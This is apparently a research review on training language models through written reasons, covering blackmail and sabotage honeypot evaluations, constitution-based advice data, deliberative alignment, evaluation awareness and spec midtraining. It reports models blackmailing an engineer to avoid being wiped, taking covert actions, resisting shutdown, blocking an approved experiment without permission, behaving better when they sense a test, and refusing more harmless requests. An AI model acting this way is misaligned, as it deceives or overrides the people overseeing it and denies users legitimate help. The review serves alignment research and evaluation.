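The essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* describes the usual set-up, in which a model works for a company and has access to sensitive information. The model then faces either replacement or a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans.

In one blackmail scenario, the model learns from emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the man carrying out the wipe is having an affair. It can blackmail him over the affair to stop the wipe, or let the wipe go ahead. In the other two evaluations, the model can sabotage research and frame someone for a crime, respectively. The misconduct rate in these experiments is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option, averaged over the three evaluations.

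Models that choose blackmail often give reasons for it. In one run, the model wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail, but called the situation an "ethical gray area". It went ahead because being wiped would end its work for American interests, the goal in its instructions.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause of the misbehavior was that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, but it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

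### Adding ethical reasoning to the examples

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then collected the model's responses and used another model to discard those that chose the unethical option. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model used to train Claude at the time worked even less well. The researchers think this reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios.

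Next, they added an instruction to the system prompt (a developer's standing directions to a model) while the model wrote its responses, then deleted it before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and follow established rules. It also told the model to argue openly for changing any rule it found unjust, but to leave the decision to people. Training on well-behaved responses written under this instruction lowered the misconduct rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

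Two sample responses illustrate the difference. In the one written without the added instruction, an assistant that assesses ship repairs had a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discussed the safety of the ships, then declined in a sentence about its integrity. In the one written with the instruction, an assistant had a chance to alter performance data. It listed its ethical obligations, noted that altering the data would falsify records, and planned to object to the unfair measure through proper channels.

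### Advice to people facing a dilemma

Training on scenarios that closely resemble the test can improve the test result without fixing the wider problem. The researchers therefore built a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks have become too fast for the staff to follow, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests finding out what went wrong in the earlier incident, automating only defences that are easy to reverse, and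 speeding up the approval process.

Only 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the misconduct rate to about 1%, the same as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Well-behaved honeypot responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot responses with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
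| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, where training on honeypot transcripts hadn't improved conduct. The comparison included a model trained on the 85-million-token honeypot set. The responses in that set reasoned about ethics, but those reasons don't seem to have carried over well to different situations. The variety of the advice, or its distance from the test, may have mattered as much as its reasoning.

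### The final rewrite

The researchers made the advice dataset in six steps, using Claude Sonnet 4 for the writing:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Draft a prompt for each situation.
4. Review the prompt and improve it, for instance by making the user sound more like a real person.
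5. Generate a response with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution to the model again, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

They then trained new models with individual steps left out. Without the prompt review in step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, only slightly below the original model's 22%.

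The responses before the rewrite already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and advice about a dilemma normally includes some explanation. Including reasons in the training target was therefore not enough. The rewrite must have changed something important, but the experiment doesn't show what. It may have improved the arguments, changed the recommendations, or made the assistant more cautious or more respectful of oversight.

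This result also complicates the claim that advice needs 28 times less data. According to the full report, the honeypot responses came from prompting alone, without a rewrite against the constitution. Advice without the rewrite did much worse than the honeypot responses with ethical reasoning (19% compared with 3%), so the reduction in data came from combining advice with rewriting. The researchers report no test of honeypot responses rewritten in the same way, which they would have needed to separate the two effects.

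### Reasons shown to the user

In these experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation that accompanies advice or an action in the visible response. The researchers turned off extended thinking, Claude's separate reasoning trace, in all of these datasets, so the models did not train on private deliberation before the response.

After training on advice, a model in the blackmail scenario wrote out five options. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and spreading gossip about the affair as an abuse of private information. It noted that the company's leaders had approved the wipe, and decided to comply. This reasoning looks much better than the earlier argument about American interests, but the study reports no test, like the one Wang and colleagues ran on arithmetic, of whether changing a step of the argument would change the action.

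### Did the reasons cause the improvement?

If the reasons caused the gain, removing them while keeping the same actions should undo most of it. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run that test. Their nearest comparison is between the honeypot responses that gave 15% and those that gave 3%, but the two sets differed in several ways.

The added instruction told the model to think carefully, but also told it what to value. One response included "I am explicitly opposed to deception", which closely follows the instruction. Because the researchers deleted the instruction before training, they trained the model to describe itself this way unprompted. The model may have learned a description of its own character, or a habit of deferring to people, without getting any better at weighing reasons. The plain responses also contained some reasoning, as the ship-repair example shows, so the 15% result isn't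 a true measure of answer-only training.

Two accounts of the work also differ on how the researchers produced the better responses. In the shorter one, Kutasov and colleagues say they rewrote existing responses to include deliberation, but according to the full report, the researchers had the model write new ones under an added instruction. A new response can differ from the original in tone, content and what the assistant does instead of misbehaving, whereas a light rewrite could have kept the action and most of the wording.

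The researchers checked some other explanations. When they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, the results were similar, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. They also tried instructions that each covered only one value, such as honesty, transparency or deference to people, but none worked as well as the instruction that combined them.

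Two of their other findings show that conduct can improve without any change to the reasons. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on well-behaved responses to prompts that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This lowered the misconduct rate more than training on the same responses without that instruction. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations and made the system prompts more varied. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the honeypots. Part of the original problem may have been that its safety training didn't look like work with tools.

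Several comparisons would help to isolate the effect of reasons:

- Remove the ethical reasons from each response and keep the action or recommendation.
- Replace the reasons with neutral text of the same length.
- Swap reasons between examples, as researchers have done with classifiers and arithmetic.
- Put the responses through the same rewriting process, but with a document that says nothing about ethics.

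Other researchers have since tried versions of some of these, using much smaller models.

### A rule about boxes

An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, shows why the neutral text matters. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy. It boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. It stayed as high when they excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so direct training on the boxed answers wasn't necessary.

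But the sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems" raised the rate to 62.5%, although it doesn't mention boxes. This increase was about 60% of the gain from stating the rule. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain these results, though they suggest that the most effective sentence may make any question look like a problem that needs a formatted answer. Without a neutral control, researchers running an experiment on ethics could mistake this kind of effect for learning from reasons.

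The sentence about boxing states a policy more than a reason. It probably works because a model that has just stated a policy tends to follow it. Something similar could happen when Claude writes that it opposes deception and then acts accordingly. That would be useful, but it wouldn't require Claude to understand why deception is wrong.

### The same advice for different reasons

De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to the missing ethical test with advice about animals. GPT-4.1 answered questions such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. One version of the answer recommended moving the spider because spiders may be able to suffer, and another because moving it avoids a mess. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,500 examples of each kind and tested it on 200 new prompts.

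The models trained on moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the one trained on practical reasons. They also gave normal answers to coding and factual science questions, where animal welfare was irrelevant. However, the judge scored how much concern each response expressed, and expressions of concern had been removed from the practical version of the training data. The result therefore shows that the models learned to give moral reasons on new topics, but not that those reasons changed their recommendations or would change their actions.

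Training on reasons can also strengthen bad conduct. In another experiment, the training responses argued for keeping the assistant running because shutdown would lose things such as unfinished work and knowledge of its users. Across 36 simulated conversations about shutdown or replacement, the model resisted most after training on the version with the most explicit first-person reasons. The other version removed the assistant's personal stake but still argued for continued operation on practical grounds, so the experiment compared two kinds of reason. It suggests that explanation strengthens a trait whether or not the trait is desirable.

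Qwen3.5-4B forgot less when it was trained on reasons it had rewritten itself, but the trained traits were weaker. Its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from about 73% to 67 to 69% with its own rewrites, and to 57 to 60% with rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice it had written itself, which may have limited forgetting.

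### Ethical advice and careful gardening

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) reports a larger test of the advice method. Claude Opus 5 generated two sets of documents through nearly the same process, including the final rewrite. One set followed Claude's constitution. The other covered subjects such as gardening and travel, and followed an invented handbook on careful work that contained no ethics. Each set had about 45 million tokens, about 5 million of them advice and the rest stories.

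The researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B and left the model's original weights unchanged. One kind adjusted some of the weights while the model ran, and the other adjusted its internal activity. The researchers then gave the model scenarios in which it could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often the model leaked the information, averaged over three training runs.

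| Training documents | Weight add-on | Activity add-on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Careful work | 41.4% | 15.2% |
| Constitution | 1.6% | 1.5% |

With the weight add-on, only the constitution documents reduced leaking, so generating and rewriting documents wasn't enough without the ethical content. With the activity add-on, the careful-work documents produced well over half of the reduction.

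Damage to the model's ability to use tools may explain that surprising result. A leak counted only if the model carried it out with a tool, and the activity add-on trained on careful work lowered the model's score on a tool-use test from 78.3% to 44.9%. A model that is bad at using tools will leak less whatever its values are. The weight add-ons lowered the score less, and the pair from the first training run allows a fairer comparison because both lowered it by similar amounts (12 and 13 points). In that pair, the model leaked in 3.5% of cases after training on the constitution documents and in 39.4% after training on the careful-work documents.

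This is good evidence that ethical content matters, but the constitution documents contained both good conduct and reasons for it. A third set with the same conduct but no reasons would have shown what the reasons added. A method with no written reasons also did fairly well. Lowet and Kurzeja measured how the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then shifted its activity toward the pattern for harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to refuse. This reduced leaking to 8%.

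The constitution documents had drawbacks too. With the weight add-on, the model's score on a coding test fell from 45.8% to about 21%, and it refused more harmless requests. In simulated conversations, it became less willing to help with harm or encourage delusions, but its scores for self-preservation got somewhat worse. This is odd because the process for choosing advice topics focused on AIs that take extreme action in their own interest.

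### Conduct outside the familiar tests

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original blackmail test, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. But a perfect score is weak evidence about the training method, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved more often on *AM-Bench* (2026), a wider set of tests for harmful actions by AI agents, in about 7% of runs compared with 0.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This fits the view that training on honeypots generalises poorly, but the two models differ in many other ways.

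The same results show that a model can give reasons for its behaviour and still misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 justified its behaviour in nearly all the runs where it misbehaved. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62% of runs, and in most of those it seemed to recognise that the opportunity was improper.

The public scenarios have probably become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran versions of the blackmail and corporate espionage tests on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and none took a harmful action. The paper used only three runs per condition, but it concludes that a proper test needs harder and less public scenarios.

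Newer scenarios still produce misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory whose managers had approved an experiment despite concerns about the welfare of the model involved. Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards, which Anthropic trained with the methods from the advice study, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, depending on the model. They told the team each time, but the decision wasn't theirs to make. Their apparent motive was ethical, so a model that takes ethical reasons seriously may still need to learn when to leave a decision to people.

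These rates don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures. The tests could also understate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, even if it never mentions being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their tests cover a finite set of situations, so they can't rule out harmful actions in others. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, with one company's data and training system, and they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't claim that training on reasons would stop a model from learning to reward hack if later training rewards hacking.

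Reinforcement learning that directly rewards beneficial traits can also improve conduct. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that this training improved behaviour across different subjects, types of test and attempts to provoke misconduct. Training on written explanations is therefore not the only way to improve a model's behaviour well beyond its training examples.

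## Can a model be trained to reason from written rules, including new ones?

Anthropic used its constitution to write and revise the advice that Claude trained on. Other researchers have trained models to consult written rules directly, by picking out the rule that bears on a request and reasoning from it before they answer. This can call for three separate abilities. Suppose a developer has a rule against helping people hide from the police:

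- Recalling a rule means bringing it up when a request calls for it, even though nobody has put it in the prompt.
- Applying a rule to a new case means seeing that it covers, say, a request for untraceable payments that the user has written in code.
- Applying a new rule means working out what follows from a rule the model never trained on, such as a hospital's instruction not to recommend doses.

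### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it to train o1, its first reasoning model. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, blame many failures of earlier safety training on two limitations. Models had to answer at once, however hard the case, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. Even in Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, written principles only helped to produce the labels. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out, the model never trained on the principles themselves. Deliberative alignment puts them into the training target:

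1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give it a request along with OpenAI's policy for that type of request (violence, for example). It writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, then an answer.
3. Have a judge model that can also see the policy score the results, and keep the best.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts.
5. Fine-tune the model on the traces and answers that remain.
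6. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as a reward.

Nobody has to write an answer or a trace by hand. For a request x, a policy s, a trace r and an answer a, the first five steps amount to

(r, a) drawn from p(r, a | x, s), then loss = −log p(r, a | x)

The policy s does not appear in the loss, so the model can predict a rule quoted in a trace only if it has learned that rule. Fine-tuning therefore teaches recall. The model also has to learn which policy is relevant, because requests no longer come with the right one attached. Traces written with the right answer in view made poor training data for maths, but here the model writing the traces has only the rule and still has to work out what it implies.

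In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge sees the model's answers but not its reasoning. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains that this is meant to avoid teaching the model to hide bad thoughts, as happened in Google's accidental training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that step 3 still selects reasoning traces partly for how they read. The method therefore reduces the pressure to hide bad thoughts but doesn't remove it.

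One of o1's reasoning traces shows it recalling a policy and applying it. A user sent a message in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher, and told the model not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the message in its reasoning and found that the user ran a porn site and was asking about payments the police couldn't trace. It noted that running the site might be legal, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

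### Knowing a rule and using it

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. This comparison can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed, since o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including its general ability to reason. Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that leave out parts of a method, and concluded that fine-tuning on the traces gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. They report that the training generalised well to safety scenarios unlike those it had covered. This is evidence that the model can apply known rules to new cases, but not that it can apply new rules, since the policies were still OpenAI's own.

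A model may learn to recite a rule long before it learns to use it. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of fine-tuning gives equal importance to the text of a rule and the analysis that follows. Suppose a trace quotes 60 tokens of a rule, then uses 20 tokens to work out whether the rule covers the request. The quotation can be the same in thousands of examples, while the analysis changes every time. If the model gives each quoted token a probability of 0.99 and each token of analysis 0.5, its average loss is 0.18. If it gave the quoted tokens 0.5 as well, the loss would be 0.69. Memorizing the quotation can therefore cut the loss by about three quarters without improving how the model applies the rule.

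Elaborate deliberation may not always be necessary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on simple reasoning made models comparably safe. The quality of the traces depends on which model writes them. Several later projects trained one model on traces written by another. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger models gave safer responses when given the policy.

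Rules also leave a lot unsettled. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) builds on deliberative alignment but adds example cases to the rules, because the safe response often depends on the situation. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the AI commentator Zvi says he thinks deliberative alignment works well for a model that already has good aims and makes mistakes within a fixed set of written rules. If its aims are bad, he argues, careful reasoning about the rules will only help it do the wrong thing. A reader of his essay asked what a model should do when an action might break a rule, or when every available action breaks one.

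### A test against covert misbehaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried the method on a problem closer to Zvi's worry. They wrote a short specification with principles that included taking no covert actions and being open with people, and trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason from it. Covert actions included lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers used 26 kinds of test with more than 180 environments, and most of this material was very different from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

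In some of the remaining failures, a model cited the rules correctly in its reasoning but failed to apply them and took a covert action. In others, it misquoted the rules, for instance to argue that its goal required deception. Sometimes a model also reasoned its way to the right action and then did something else, and improving the reasoning alone would not fix those cases.

Two further experiments showed limits to the training's effect. In one, the researchers first gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. Training on the specification suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the other, they took a safety-trained model and trained it further on performance alone. It became more deceptive again and referred to the specification less often. Later training can evidently weaken a model's recall of the rules, so a developer who adds another round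 should measure covert actions again afterwards.

### Did the models know they were being tested?

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added some, covert actions became rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models believing they were being tested. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* also notes that a model's awareness of its situation can suppress visible scheming without changing its aims. The edits don't show that awareness explains the whole fall from 13.0% to 0.4%, but they make that figure a poor guide to how o3 would behave in real use.

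The problem has since grown. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

A model that never mentions a test may still distinguish one from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in a model's activity between the two kinds of prompt as a direction for "being tested", then checked whether it separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen test question scored as more test-like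 than a randomly chosen chat message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

At least 93.9% of the models' written responses to the honesty questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The internal measure was also little or no better than a random direction at predicting which questions would prompt a remark about testing. So an evaluator can learn very little from a model's silence about testing. However, the internal measure may partly reflect differences in subject and style between chat messages and honesty questions. Pushing a model's internal activity towards the "being tested" side made it write more about being tested, but the study didn't measure whether it also became more honest.

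Heidari and colleagues could examine each stage of training for the two Olmo models. The distinction already existed after pretraining and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, so developers can't easily avoid it by leaving out a later stage.

### Training with changing principles

Deliberative alignment and teaching a spec through documents, two methods that Anthropic has compared, both store a particular set of rules in a model's weights. A hospital or bank that wants a chatbot to follow its own rules normally writes them in the system prompt instead. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally better than others at following specifications supplied in this way. It also proposes a method that needs no further training, in which the model first considers the rules about being useful, then checks its plan against the safety rules near the end of its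 reasoning, and finally checks the plan against all the rules.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train this ability directly. Their method keeps the rules in the prompt and changes them from one example to the next. The training target for a request x and a set of principles C is a text o with up to four parts: a draft response, an assessment that ends in KEEP or REVISE, a critique, and a revised response. The loss is

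loss = −log p(o | C, x)

The model is given the principles, C, as part of its input, so it does not have to memorise them, and no single set of principles will fit all the examples.

In one example, a user asks for help promoting separatism, and the draft is a flat refusal. The assessment is positive about the caution but rates two principles, on informed advice and adapting to the user's purpose, as barely met because the draft offers no lawful alternative. The verdict is REVISE. The critique includes a recommendation to keep the refusal and add peaceful options, and the revised response contains suggestions for community forums and educational campaigns.

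Bell and colleagues collected principles that people had proposed for AI in general, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way. They used 125 for training and kept 16 others for the final test. Each example in the first phase came with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from the 125. There are more than a trillion ways to choose 8, so the same combination rarely if ever appeared twice. Many of the requests were designed to provoke harmful or controversial answers, so the principles were hard to satisfy by default.

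Training has two phases. In the first, the model being trained writes the draft, and GPT-4.1 writes the assessment and any critique and revision. The researchers discard some of the KEEP examples so that two thirds of the rest contain a revision, then fine-tune the model on the full texts. The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which a judge model makes two main comparisons:

- The new draft against a response from the original, untrained model. A win adds to the reward and a loss subtracts from it.
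- The revision against the model's own draft, scored in a similar way.

The model earns a bonus for winning both comparisons. Without the first comparison, a model could earn reward by writing a bad draft and then repairing it. The reward also includes a ranking of several attempts at the same request, a score for following the format, and a length penalty above 512 tokens.

### Results on new principles

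The researchers trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge which of two responses followed the given principles better, and counted a tie as half a win. On the 16 new principles, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7% of comparisons with their untrained originals, which were given the same principles in a system prompt. The trained models won 66.8 to 86.9% of comparisons against explicit prompting, a harder test in which separate prompts led the original model through the assessment, critique and revision.

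The new principles came from the same pool as the training principles, so some may closely resemble them. Medicine and finance are a better test, because training covered neither. The 9 principles for medicine and 22 for finance came from published professional ethics, and the requests were adversarial. The table shows the trained models' win rates against explicit prompting, in percent. The second column includes only cases in which both methods revised their draft.

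| Model | New principles | New principles, both revised | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2 | 64.6 | 57.2 | 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 85.7 |

Win rates against plain system prompts ranged from 51.5% to 82.4% in finance and from 63.0% to 90.5% in medicine. All of these were gains except Mistral's 51.5%, which was too close to 50% to count as one.

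For some models, much of the advantage came from revising more often. The trained Qwen model revised every draft, while the original revised only 21% of the time when explicitly prompted. When the trained and original versions both revised, the two trained Olmo models' leads were small enough to be due to chance. The trained Tulu and Mistral models kept most or all of their leads, which is better evidence that they had learned to criticise and revise well.

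The reinforcement learning phase raised Tulu's win rate against explicit prompting from 64.4% after fine-tuning alone to 86.9%. When the original Tulu model served as the judge in that phase, the win rate was 79.7%, so most of the extra gain didn't depend on a stronger judge. The experiments don't show how much varying the principles during training helps. The method won 77% of comparisons with Constitutional AI on new principles, but the two methods differ in several other ways. Training in the same format on one fixed set of principles would have been a cleaner test.

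### Serious violations and harmful principles

A model can have a high average win rate and still give a few very bad responses. Bell and colleagues therefore had a judge score each response on each principle separately, and counted the two lowest scores as violations. On the new principles, all five trained models committed significantly fewer violations than the original models with a system prompt, and all except Qwen committed fewer than the originals with explicit prompting. The evidence from other fields is more limited. Tulu and Mistral improved significantly on system prompts in both finance and medicine. Both also improved on explicit prompting in finance, but only Tulu did in medicine.

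Training a model to follow whatever principles it receives might also make it follow bad ones. When the researchers supplied principles that encouraged harm, both the trained and original models still complied with harmful requests in well under 1% of cases. The trained models refused about as often as the originals did with a system prompt, but only 7.5% of their refusals gave no explanation or alternative, compared with 18.1% of the originals'. The method can't yet mark one principle as more important than another, so it doesn't resolve the problem of conflicting rules that Zvi's reader raised.

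All of these tests judged written responses. Unlike the honeypot evaluations, none gave a model tools and an opportunity to misbehave. The visible drafts and critiques also don't establish whether the reasoning is faithful. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to write final responses that don't reflect the reasoning before them.

### How much depends on the judge

A model trained to win a judge's approval may learn what judges like. In earlier experiments, assistants learned tricks that also fooled a judge they hadn't trained with. Bell and colleagues reduced this risk by using a GPT model as the judge in training and a Claude model as the judge in evaluation. They also hired 162 people to make some of the same comparisons.

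Claude agreed with the human majority on 90 to 100% of items, depending on the field, when the trained model was compared with a plain system prompt, but on only 47 to 61% when it was compared with explicit prompting. People often disagreed with each other on those items too, so the differences were probably subtle. The human majority still preferred the trained model to explicit prompting in 77% of cases on the new principles, 67% in finance and 75% in medicine, compared with 84%, 83% and 92% for Claude on the same items. The trained model therefore seems better than explicit prompting, but Claude's judgments probably exaggerate the difference. Each human figure is based on only 15 to 28 items, and the paper gives two different names for the model that wrote the responses. If it was Tulu, the name given in one caption, people checked only the model with the best results.

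Length may also have helped the trained models. Their final responses were about twice as long on average as those from explicit prompting, although both judges had instructions not to reward length. Among cases in which both methods revised and the trained model's response was no longer than the other, Tulu still won 75.8% and Mistral 73.1%, but Olmo-3-7B lost its small lead, winning 45.2%. Qwen and the larger Olmo model had almost no responses short enough to include.

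The judge, Claude, did worst on law. Bell and colleagues left law out of their main results because Claude's verdicts changed so much with the number of principles. Claude preferred the trained Qwen model to explicit prompting only 12% of the time with a sample of 12 legal principles, but 47% of the time with all 53. On 80% of items, a majority of people shown responses under the 12 principles preferred the trained model they saw. This human check didn't clearly cover Qwen, so its 12% could mean either that Claude judged badly or that Qwen applied those principles badly.

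## Can the reasons be taught separately from the behaviour?

Deliberative alignment and the advice dataset for Claude both put reasons and behaviour in the same training examples. A developer can also separate them by first training a model on documents that explain how it should behave and why, then fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour. If this works, the examples may not need to include reasons, because the model has already learned them.

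The documents are ordinary prose, such as articles and stories, usually written by another language model. The model trains on them the same way it trained on text in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this technique to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model usually applied these facts in related tasks, like writing code for a smart oven, and kept to them when another model argued against them. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text. The technique was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. These experiments concerned facts, and a model could learn what its developer values without acting on those values.

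### Two explanations for the same preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining, can determine what it learns from later examples. They wrote two model specs for an assistant that prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

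The copy trained on affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

The cheese preferences fit both values, so more conversations of the same kind couldn't have settled which one the model should learn. The documents seem to make one explanation of the examples more likely before fine-tuning begins, like the starting probabilities in the theory of learning from traces.

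However, documents about American culture might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects by calculating

interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly a model expresses the value. Suppose the documents alone add 10 points and the cheese conversations alone add 5. If the two together add 15, the interaction is zero, and the documents haven't changed what the model learns from the conversations. If they add 30, the interaction is 15 points.

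Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model had the largest interaction for pro-American values (0.16) but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they ran each case once, whereas Li and colleagues used four runs. Even so, the original result looks less dependable than it did when only one model had been tested.

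### From conversations to an agent's actions

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In their spec on self-preservation and protecting one's goals, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations that followed it. They tested the models on email scenarios like the blackmail honeypot, where the harmful options included leaking company data and putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning conversations did not involve tools, long contexts or temptations that the models had to discover for themselves.

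For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations with reasoning traces but no documents, following the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models. The table shows misconduct rates in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retest | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
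| Conversations with traces | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then conversations with traces | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The documents greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, traces alone already prevented most of it, and adding the documents lowered the rate by only three more points in the retest. The comparison also leaves out the reinforcement learning that normally follows in deliberative alignment.

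The lowest rates came from using documents and traces together, so they don't show that documents can replace traces. Li and colleagues got better evidence for that by removing the traces from the conversations. On both models, training on documents and then on these conversations led to less misconduct than training on conversations with traces but no documents. A model can therefore benefit from reasons it learned separately from the examples. The assistant's visible replies may still have contained some reasons, though, so these examples weren't necessarily answer-only targets.

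### How much training data the documents save

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given misconduct rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without traces and 10 times fewer with traces.

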